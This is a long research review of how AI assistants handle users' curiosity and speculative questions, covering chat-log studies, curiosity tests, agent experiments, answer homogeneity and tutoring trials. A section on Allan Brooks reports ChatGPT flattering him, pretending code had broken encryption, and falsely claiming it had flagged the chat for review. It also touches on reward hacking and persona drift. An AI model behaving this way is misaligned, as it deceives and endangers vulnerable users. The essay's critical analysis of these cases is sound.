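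| Curiosity-oriented | Causal | Why do you think the Earth doesn't fall into the sun? |
| Curiosity-oriented | Exploratory | What else might keep moving in this way? |
| Curiosity-oriented | Reflective | What makes you think the orbits are perfect? |
| Curiosity-oriented | Perspective-taking | How would someone who thought the sun went round the Earth explain this? |
| Curiosity-oriented | Counterfactual | What would happen if the Earth slowed down? |
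| Other | Context request | Which planet is your project about? |
| Other | Clarification | Do you mean the Earth or the moon? |
| Other | Task management | Would you like this as a table? |
| Other | Engagement maintenance | Shall I go on? |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | What is your home address? |
| Problematic | Leading | Isn't it obvious that somebody designed this? |

A program picked out everything in the assistants' replies that looked like a question. Many of these were lines in quizzes, interviews or stories the assistants had written, rather than questions to the user. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, used the user's previous message and the full reply to filter out these false matches and classify the rest. On a sample that three people also labelled, its labels for whether a question was curiosity-oriented matched theirs 92% of the time.

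| Dataset | Candidates | Real questions to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share of candidates | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26% | 39% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 24% | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 17% | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22% | 29% |

In their summary, Borah and colleagues call curiosity-oriented questions rare, at 17–28% of all questions. Their detailed counts give 17–26%, and those percentages include the false candidates. Among questions that an assistant actually asked a user, the share is 21–39%, a minority but hardly rare. None of these percentages measures how often assistants ask questions, because replies without a question aren't counted.

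The most common curiosity-oriented questions were about information gaps, causes and further possibilities. Assistants seldom asked users to examine their own assumptions, consider another viewpoint or imagine a changed condition, such as the Earth slowing down.

Assistants asked more curious questions when users invited discussion. In WildChat, 69.5% of the classified questions that followed a user's argument were curiosity-oriented, as were about 57% of those that followed a "why" or "how" question. Fewer curiosity-oriented questions followed requests that fully specified a task. The topic labels are rough because Borah and colleagues assigned them by matching keywords, but the pattern makes sense. The assistants seem to have responded to users' curiosity more than they introduced it.

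The share of curiosity-oriented questions also differed by model. Excluding unclear and problematic questions, it was 54% of the questions GPT-4 asked, 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 20% for the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. But people may have brought different questions to different models, and a model that mostly received arguments would have had more chances to ask about assumptions.

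### What users did next

Borah and colleagues then looked at whether users became more curious after a model asked a curiosity-oriented question. They matched each such question with one of another kind, asked by a model from the same family on the same broad topic. They chose the match with the most similar preceding conversation, based on features such as the length of the user's last message and the number of questions in it, and compared what the two users wrote next.

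The same small model labelled whether these next messages showed curiosity. The share that did was 12.1 percentage points higher after curiosity-oriented questions in WildChat, 13.7 points higher in ShareGPT and 9.5 points higher in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 1.5 points higher in the much smaller OASST1. Users also wrote more, by about 11 words in WildChat and three in ShareGPT, but did not consistently ask more questions. The chance that the next message contained a question of any kind was 2 points higher in WildChat, but 3.5 points lower in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.8 points lower in ShareGPT.

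Some of this difference arises because the questions being compared call for different kinds of answers. A user can fully answer "Shall I go on?" with "yes", but even a bored user who replies out of politeness will need a sentence to explain what makes them think the orbits are perfect, and that sentence may well contain "because". Borah and colleagues count such words as signs that a user is reasoning. Their judge was supposed to distinguish curiosity from merely answering the assistant, so its verdicts are better evidence than the word counts.

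A bigger difficulty is that assistants tend to ask curiosity-oriented questions of users who are already curious. For example, an assistant might ask what would count as evidence when one user writes three paragraphs arguing that time is an illusion, but ask whether the user wants more detail when another types only "is time real". The first user's next message will probably be more curious whatever the assistant says. Matching is meant to prevent comparisons between such different users, but it worked only partly. Users who got curiosity-oriented questions were using more words associated with reasoning before the assistant asked them, by about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations depending on the dataset. The replies containing those questions were also much longer in three of the four datasets, by 0.8 standard deviations in WildChat.

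Borah and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, and most of the associations remained. They could not adjust for what the logs don't record, such as whether the user had been wondering about time for years or had an hour to spare, so they call their results associations rather than effects. The association with reasoning words was strongest among users whose previous message contained the most of them, and small or mixed among the rest. If the questions have an effect, it may be to encourage people who are already thinking rather than to start others thinking.

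The five-turn follow-up gives even less reason for confidence. Borah and colleagues followed a separate sample of conversations through the user's next five messages, and the confidence interval for the difference in curiosity included zero at every message. Users who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed less curiosity than the comparison group in the first three messages, the same amount in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth.

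The sample is far too small to show that curiosity emerges gradually, though the researchers suggest it may and describe the late crossover as encouraging. It contained 1,861 messages, or about 186 per group at each step if evenly divided. With curiosity in roughly half of the messages, chance alone could easily move the difference between groups by 10 percentage points in either direction.

The first message after the question also shows a clear gain in one analysis and a small loss in the other, which is odd. The follow-up used a different model as its judge and a broader definition of curiosity, and it included only conversations that went on for at least five more messages. People who keep talking for that long are probably interested already, whichever question they were asked, so the follow-up could miss a benefit to people who would otherwise have stopped. Alternatively, the gain in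 the matched comparison could be due more to the users than to the questions.

One conversation from the follow-up illustrates the kind of effect the researchers hoped to find. An assistant asked whether a meritocracy based on education increases or reduces inequality. The conversation moved on, but five messages later the user asked whether schools themselves subscribe to meritocratic ideology. The assistant's question may have stayed with the user, though someone discussing meritocracy could easily have thought to ask about schools without it.

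An experiment that randomly assigned which question each user gets could separate these possibilities. Borah and colleagues surveyed participants' preferences, and participants most often chose direct answers, but they were comparing replies to other people's messages, and the survey did not follow anyone's own inquiry.

The logs are also old. They come mostly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, early versions of Claude and open models of the same period. In OASST1, people wrote the assistant's replies. Current models are several generations newer and were trained differently. People also use chatbots differently now. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared donated conversations with two OpenAI models and found that the share about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the share about health was 33% higher and the share involving role-play was nearly three times as high.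 Patterns from when people mostly tested chatbots and asked them for code may not hold for people who confide in them.

### A question about pi

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, watched a video with his eight-year-old son about memorising 300 digits of pi. The video made him curious, so he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Three weeks later he believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could bring down the internet. The New York Times obtained his whole conversation history and published an account that August, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

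The conversation began well, with ChatGPT explaining pi and then discussing number theory and physics with Brooks. When Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, identified this as the turning point, after which ChatGPT moved from accurate explanation to flattery.

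Brooks was sceptical when ChatGPT described a vague idea of his about mathematics and time as revolutionary. At midnight, eight hours after he had asked about pi, he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He would ask for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

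Brooks and ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", after its central idea that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. According to Futurism, once they had settled on the name, ChatGPT asked, "Ready to start framing the core principles under this new name?" In Borah and colleagues' scheme, that is engagement maintenance at best, and arguably a leading question, because it presupposes that there are principles to frame. A curiosity-oriented question would have helped Brooks more. If ChatGPT had asked what it would mean for the number seven to change over time, he might have noticed that the theory didn't explain this.

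ChatGPT said the theory could help with logistics, astronomy and cryptography, and Brooks asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote some real programs to try to break the encryption that protects payments and communications, and when these made little progress, it pretended they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, said it mixed the precise technical meanings of words with their informal ones. Brooks didn't have the training to see this in replies that were long, orderly and confident and that looked like mathematics.

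ChatGPT told Brooks that broken encryption would put the world in danger and that he should warn people. It drafted messages, which he sent to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. The only reply came from a mathematician at a federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence showed how serious the findings were and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. By then he was missing meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual. The conversation had taken 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

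He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini replied that the chance of its being true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the work was not real.

Gemini seems to have helped Brooks because he presented the whole story in one message, with no history of agreement behind it, rather than because it was simply the better model. When The New York Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of his conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply, both carried on much as ChatGPT had, whatever point they started from. Toner compares chatbots to improvisers, who build on whatever the scene has already established. After days of talk about a breakthrough, agreeing again fitted the conversation. This is a reason to doubt any reassurance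 an assistant gives within the conversation that produced an idea, even when the user sincerely asks for criticism.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the full transcript. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he concluded that OpenAI already had automatic classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected them to anything that would intervene. He also found that after Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told him it had flagged the conversation for review by OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI himself, and Adler found its replies largely generic, including advice on personalisation settings. Adler proposes, among other things, that the product nudge people to end long sessions and start new ones.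 That fits what happened with Gemini, though ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats could carry the old story into a new session.

Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes another case, in which philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led a man in upstate New York to believe that it was alive. The man, identified by his middle name, James, spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. He was still planning this when he read about Brooks and recognised himself in the story.

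Both men suffered the worst harm after they began acting on their ideas. Brooks's question about pi turned into a business and then an emergency. James recalls when a "creative, philosophical, quasi-spiritual thing" became a mission. A flattering reply gives a false belief to someone who is only wondering whether a machine could be conscious, but it can lead someone with a project to lose money, work and sleep. An assistant could become more critical when a practical plan appears, because the user is now relying on an idea that was harmless to play with even if false.

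### The rollback and the estimates

Before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI already knew that its model could flatter people too much. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that the model had become absurdly fawning. Within days the company said it had gone back to a version with "more balanced behavior". Toner attributes such flattery partly to training on people's ratings.

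Brooks's conversation started in May, after the rollback, so the update can't have been the whole problem. He was using the version OpenAI considered more balanced when ChatGPT told him he wasn't remotely crazy. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* provides some independent support for progress, reporting that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude resisted a simulated user's delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them.

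Nobody has a good estimate of how often idle speculation ends this way. In October 2025 Nolan cited researchers who had counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. That is a minimum, because most people don't report such experiences to journalists or researchers. The support group that Brooks helped to found has around 200 members, but some of them are relatives of people who spiralled. Another founder wrote to about 25 people who had posted on Reddit and got ten replies, six of which described a death or a hospitalisation. The harm can therefore be grave, but we can't calculate a rate from these figures, because people whose conversations ended harmlessly had no reason to post.

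OpenAI reports that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, could not verify the figure, and Santa Clara University notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The figure also includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and it may miss someone who calmly believes in a worthless theory of numbers.

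Some of those people would have become ill anyway. More than one million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. About a tenth of the world's population then used ChatGPT, so if its users were typical, roughly 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The researchers in that article see no reason to think that using a chatbot can cause psychosis by itself, but suspect that it can trigger serious illness in people who were already close to it.

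Brooks's case leaves the question open. He had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, since he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic. Vasan still described ChatGPT as an accelerant that had turned a spark into a fire. The transcript supports her at least on what the assistant contributed, because it records who introduced each claim and how often Brooks tried to check.

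One transcript can't show whether speculation carries more risk than other uses of an assistant. Brooks had also asked ChatGPT about recipes, his divorce and a dog that had eaten shepherd's pie, and none of those conversations went wrong. But many people must have asked about pi without coming to harm. To measure the risk, researchers would have to compare conversations that began with the same sort of question and find out what distinguished the few that went wrong. Only the AI companies hold enough records to do this.

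## Tests of models on speculative and open-ended questions

Researchers can't use records of real conversations to separate a model's habits from those of the people who chose to talk to it. In a controlled test, they decide what the model sees, run the same situation many times, and can put people in that situation for comparison. But most of these tests have no user, so they are better evidence about a model's own tendencies than about whether it would help someone curious about the planets.

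### Curiosity in a questionnaire and in games

Psychologists often measure people's curiosity with questionnaires. In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave one such questionnaire to nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The respondent rates how well each of 24 statements fits on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement is "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn". Some statements concern "joyous exploration", or pleasure in learning new things. Others concern "deprivation sensitivity", or frustration at an unsolved problem, which is close to the feeling of lack that Litman described.

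People averaged 5.03 on joyous exploration, and the models' averages ranged from 5.03 to 7.00. All nine models scored higher than people on deprivation sensitivity, but lower on thrill seeking and on tolerance of the stress that new situations can bring.

A model can describe itself as curious without acting that way, so the researchers also adapted three games from experiments with people. In the first, the model fills in the missing letters of a word and then chooses whether to see the answer. *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that models looked 70% to 80% of the time, while people looked 37.8% of the time. In the second game, the model is in a submarine and opens one of two windows, one of which could show a wider range of fish. Every model chose that window less often than people did. In the third, the model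 chats for ten rounds with a stranger played by another model, and the researchers count its questions. Overall, the models asked about as many as people do.

The result of the word game is hard to interpret. In the 2025 version's example prompt, players lose part of their reward if they check the answer, whereas the 2026 version describes checking as having no penalty. If checking did reduce the reward, people had a reason to hold back that hardly applies to a model with nothing to spend a reward on. Checking quickly is also an uncertain sign of curiosity, since the students in Metcalfe's experiments waited longer for answers they were curious about. The count of questions has a similar weakness. One sample conversation includes "Do you have any exciting plans for the weekend?", which is friendly but doesn't invite anyone to examine a reason or an assumption.

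In 2025 the researchers concluded that models generally show stronger curiosity than people, but in 2026 they concluded from the same questionnaire scores that models have no stable trait of curiosity. The second conclusion fits the data better. People who agree with one statement about an aspect of curiosity tend to agree with the others about that aspect. The usual measure of this consistency was at least 0.80 for people on every aspect, but ranged from 0.29 to 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.1 was perfectly consistent on joyous exploration only because it gave itself the highest mark every time.

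Wang and colleagues also shifted the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by telling it that it was a curious student or a human with no emotions. A user can therefore learn little from an assistant's remarks about its own interests, especially as the operator may have written its persona. All nine models are now well behind current ones, so this sensitivity to personas will probably stay relevant longer than the scores.

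Curious behaviour can still be useful when no trait lies behind it. The researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to ask itself questions such as "why" and "what if" while it reasoned, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 59.5% to 65.8%. The ordinary instruction to think step by step raised it to 63.7%. However, the questioning replies were nearly twice as long as the step-by-step ones, so some of the extra gain may have come from more reasoning. The model was also questioning itself about problems with known answers, so the method might improve the answers users get without necessarily helping them ask better questions.

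### How agents respond to a surprise

Part of being curious is noticing things you weren't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether language models do this when acting as agents, which carry out tasks by sending commands to a computer. The researchers left the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In two sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was an extra command whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task".

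| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied computer tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks such as sending messages) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the open Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A that the researchers had trained further. The file's name had little effect on how often agents used it. In one comparison on SWE-Bench, agents used SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7%.

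There is fairly good evidence that the agents overlooked the solution, rather than avoiding the file because opening it might be cheating or the file might be a trap. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning that agents wrote after seeing a solution they never used. It found no cases in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 5% of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. On every set of tasks, at least half of these agents never mentioned the solution. However, a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence what it does.

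The agents could use a solution when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b normally used the solution in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when the researchers asked the agent, as soon as the file appeared, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. At the lowest reasoning effort, the model used the solution in only 11% of runs.

Agents given a specialised tool for editing files completed more tasks, but in the same set-up on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution fell from 17% to 11%. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated tool uses it straight away instead of looking around first.

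Training on a narrow range of tasks had a similar drawback. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of new ones on a single attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a broader set. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained model did slightly better, apparently because its attempts differed more from one another. The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to surprises, and none worked.

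The paper concludes that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover, even with the best settings. That holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but not for all of Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 saw the solution in 78.6% of runs and used it in 49.9%, or nearly two-thirds of the runs in which it saw the solution.

These results come from agents working on tasks with a definite goal, so they apply to conversation only by analogy. But a user who says that the planets keep their orbits "perfectly" has also said something slightly unexpected, and an assistant following a plan to explain gravity could easily overlook it. If assistants respond as the agents did, a short instruction to consider whether the user's message contains anything unexpected might help.

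### Choosing what to learn

People who pursue questions for their own sake also have to choose which questions to pursue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 175 people and five models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. After 12 practice rounds, players had 144 rounds to choose a potion and guess its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so they were learning mostly for the sake of it.

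Each model played a text version 50 times. The researchers later added GPT-5.4, a newer model that could play the original version in a web browser.

| Player | Correct recipes in free rounds | Correct recipes in surprise test | Chose the same potion as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
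| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur (trained to imitate people in experiments) | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, in a browser | 27% | 18% | 84% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. People gradually worked out several recipes, and many then practised them in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in every run and usually failed to find its recipe. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients even after they had failed.

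Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It returned to the same potion about as often as people did and learned nearly every recipe, but its scores varied much less between runs than scores varied between people.

More reasoning didn't make GPT-5 any more exploratory. When the researchers had it think through each choice, it got 99% of its free rounds right but only 32% of the test. Telling models to behave like a student in a psychology experiment changed little.

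Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits an easy source of positive feedback. This seems harsh, because the prompt introduced a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients" and didn't ask the model to learn all the potions. A model that kept filling flasks was doing what the prompt described. People weren't asked to learn all the potions either, but they may have found it dull to brew the same one 144 times. The test does show that several models treated an open invitation as a task to complete.

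The models also played a fishing game in which players sometimes do better by giving up on one kind of catch and starting on another. People tend to persist too long in this game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as long as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

Both games measure what a model chooses for itself, and a model might give a person better suggestions than it follows. But a user who asks "what should I look into next?" is asking the model to make the kind of choice the potion game tests, and the answer could depend heavily on which model they ask.

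### How alike the answers are

People who ask an assistant whether numbers exist can't tell whether others get the same reply. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries, which have no single right answer, from logged conversations with GPT-4. A model assigned each query one or more types, labelling 22.2% as hypothetical scenarios, 22.6% as analytical and interpretive questions, and 58% as creative writing. These percentages cover only the open-ended queries, which the researchers had limited to short English ones that opened a conversation.

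They then had more than 70 models answer 100 of the queries 50 times each, and reported the results for 25 models in detail. To compare the replies, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Nearly identical texts have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated ones close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same one.

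The researchers' main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". When they plotted 1,250 replies from 25 models, they saw two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. If models converge like this on speculative questions as well, a user who takes a question to a second assistant won't really get a second opinion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these findings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They objected mainly to the reference point that Jiang and colleagues used, the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.11. Replies to the same prompt share a subject, a length and a style, so they look alike even when they express different ideas, as when one calls time a river and another calls it a thief. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared same-prompt replies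 that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72.

This reduces the effect but does not remove it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues found among all pairs of replies to the same prompt, even with a setting intended to increase variety. Similarity this high is therefore two or three times as common as the shared prompt alone would explain.

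Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies and a weaver in 13.6%, and some replies contained several comparisons. In replies from 43 of the models in the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. These results show one dominant idea and many rare ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues had described two groups. This pattern is hardly more reassuring, because two people who each received one of the 750 replies at random would both get a river about 65% of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

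No one knows how this compares with what people would write. People might compare time to a river just as often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but decided not to use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues think training has to be part of it, so that users don't have to arrange for variety themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that an operator can do a good deal by changing the prompt. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The number of different ideas per subject rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance.

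In the newer sample, 132 of the 750 replies offered several metaphors for time instead of one, and most of those replies came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 things that models compared time to, 26 appeared only in replies with several metaphors. An assistant that answers a speculative question with several possibilities may therefore give users ideas that they would rarely get by repeatedly asking for a single answer.

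Similar answers are not always a fault, since two accurate summaries of what philosophers think about numbers should have a lot in common. Similarity is more of a problem for a user who already knows the standard positions and wants something new to think about. The tests also stop after one reply, whereas a conversation can move away from the standard answer as soon as the user objects to it.

Jiang and colleagues studied how models score replies when several are good, which may cause problems in training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and other models used as judges matched people's average ratings less closely when the replies were of similar quality, or when people disagreed about them. They worry that a reward model will score one of several equally good answers above the others, and that training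 will then teach the assistant to give only that one.

The worry is reasonable, but the weak correlation is partly due to how little the ratings vary. If people rate every reply in a group at about 4 out of 5, even a good scorer's marks will correlate only weakly with those ratings, just as height is a poor guide to weight among people who all weigh about the same. To show that reward models score equally good answers unfairly, researchers would need to find that the models consistently give higher scores to the same kind of answer.

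### Drift in long speculative conversations

A user who speculates with an assistant for hours depends on it to stay as careful as it was at the start. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a way to look for changes inside the model. A language model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers found a direction among these states that appears to correspond to the model's usual character as an assistant. They call it the Assistant Axis.

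To see how one could measure drift, suppose a model's state is just two numbers, and the axis weights the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.6. Early in a conversation the state is (3, 1), so the model's position is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. An hour later the state is (1, 1) and the position is 1.4, so the model has moved away from the assistant end. A real model's state has thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

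*The Assistant Axis* reports that a model's position is somewhat fragile. People can deliberately use certain prompts to push a model away from the assistant end, and it also drifts away unintentionally in some kinds of natural conversation. This drift matters to users because someone absorbed in a question about time or consciousness would have no reason to suspect that the character they were talking to had changed.

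Still, persona drift is different from bad thinking. A model could take on the voice of a poet and remain honest about what nobody knows. It could also flatter the user while still acting like an assistant, as ChatGPT arguably did with Allan Brooks when it kept eagerly offering to help him. A company could therefore use a model's position along the axis to detect a change in persona, but someone would still have to check whether the model's claims were sound.

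Researchers have also let models talk with no user present. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations in which two instances could discuss any topic and converged on spiritual themes. One plausible explanation is that each instance built on the other's last reply, with no task to return to or fact to check, so a slight leaning in one reply became stronger in the next.

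This is evidence about one superseded model's tendencies, and it doesn't show that a conversation with a person who asks about meditation will end the same way. People change the subject, get bored, and question the answers they get. The risk is greater with a user who agrees with everything, because that user behaves much like a second instance of the model.

Users may also ask a model whether it is conscious. This is a speculative question, like whether numbers exist, but here users may treat the model's statements about itself as evidence. They have reason to give those statements little weight, because a persona easily changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers about its curiosity.

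## Experiments with people

Experiments with people can test whether someone would welcome a question from an assistant, and how an assistant's help affects their interest afterwards. Borah and colleagues studied the first of these through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants in the United States read messages that users had sent to chatbots and compared three replies to each. One reply answered directly, one asked about the task or offered to continue, and one asked a curiosity-oriented question.

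In a sample item, a user is thinking about changing careers but fears regretting it. The direct answer is to compare finances, interests and skills. The task question is "Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?" The curiosity-oriented question is what would be hardest to give up about the present job and what a new career might make possible.

The 50 participants whose responses passed the quality checks most often preferred the direct answer, and most often found it natural. However, they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them more curious or more likely to continue.

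Part of that second result is built into the comparison, since only a question calls for a reply. The preference for answers is also hard to interpret. The direct answer always came first on the page, which may have helped it, but it was also the original reply from an old conversation, while a newer model had written both questions. No option gave an answer and then asked a question, as all of OpenAI's graded replies about orbits do, and participants who chose the direct answer might have preferred a reply that did both.

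Participants' reactions depended on the type of question and on what the user was doing. They tended to prefer reflective questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", and exploratory ones, such as "What else might explain this?". Counterfactual and perspective-taking questions also made them curious, but they responded least favorably to causal questions. They were most open to a question when the user faced a dilemma or was framing a creative or research project, and less open when the user wanted an explanation.

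These results count against answering "How do the planets keep their orbits?" with "Why do you think they do?", which is a causal question put to someone who wants an explanation. Yet causal questions were among the most common curiosity-oriented questions that assistants asked in the conversation logs.

### What makes a question useful

Borah and colleagues counted a person's judgment in favour of a question only if the question made the person curious, the person thought a follow-up should or could be asked, and they did not find it burdensome or unsafe. They did not treat preference as the test of a useful question. A question about someone's divorce might be intriguing but still fail because it was intrusive.

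A question was classed as useful if at least two people, and at least two-thirds of those who judged it, voted that way. The same thresholds applied to "not useful". By this standard, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and 36 were ambiguous. That makes 93 different questions, so the paper's count of 230 must include repeats, with two or three people judging each question on average. Some questions were probably ambiguous only because too few people judged them, since a question with two judges was ambiguous if they disagreed.

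The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict which of the 57 unambiguous questions people had found useful. The best classifier used the words of the user's message and of the question, and had an AUC of 0.67. If you picked one useful and one useless question at random, it would give the useful one a higher score about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. A classifier that used only the context, such as whether the user faced a dilemma, did about as well (0.66), and one that used only the type of question did worse (0.61). Calling every question useless would have been right 68.5% of the time, more often than any of the classifiers.

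Making a model ask questions is much easier than making it choose when to ask. In a pilot with 80 messages, Borah and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to ask a question if needed, and it asked one in 96% of its replies. They had picked messages where a question might help, but their participants found that most of the questions they could classify were not useful.

### Questions in place of answers

People's preferences can be a poor guide to what helps them. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared physics students at Harvard who worked through problems in class with students who heard a polished lecture on the same material. Those who worked through problems learned more but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the effort as a sign of poor learning.

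*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split when instructors tried two chatbots meant to improve their teaching. A Socratic version mostly asked questions, and a narrative version gave long replies, with a median of 1,765 words in total compared with 431 for the Socratic version. In just 39% of cases, instructors preferred the version they credited with teaching them more. Those who wanted an immediate answer tended to prefer the narrative version, and those who wanted to think more deeply tended to prefer the Socratic one. The study recorded what instructors thought they had learned but did not test it.

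*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 adults who couldn't yet write an equation for the fencing around a field. Participants practised on three problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer, a second saw the answer and a standard explanation, and a third saw both plus an explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group talked with a Socratic tutor, a language model that withheld the answer and asked about smaller parts of the problem.

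One participant forgot that a yard has two sides of each length. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then how a 10-foot gate would change it. The participant removed a whole side, and the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side. The participant then wrote the correct equation.

Asher and colleagues had predicted that the Socratic approach would take longer than an explanation, feel more burdensome and teach people no more. It did take longer, at 13.3 minutes compared with about 7. But on harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the group that got explanations, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The Socratic group did no better on two other kinds of problem, but found the session more interesting and less frustrating, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations in each case.

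The Socratic group had nearly twice as much practice time, which could explain some of the gain in scores. Extra time alone seems less likely to explain why a session about fences was less frustrating. Within that group, people who worked out more of their errors with the tutor were more interested and less frustrated, though they may have found the subject easier to begin with.

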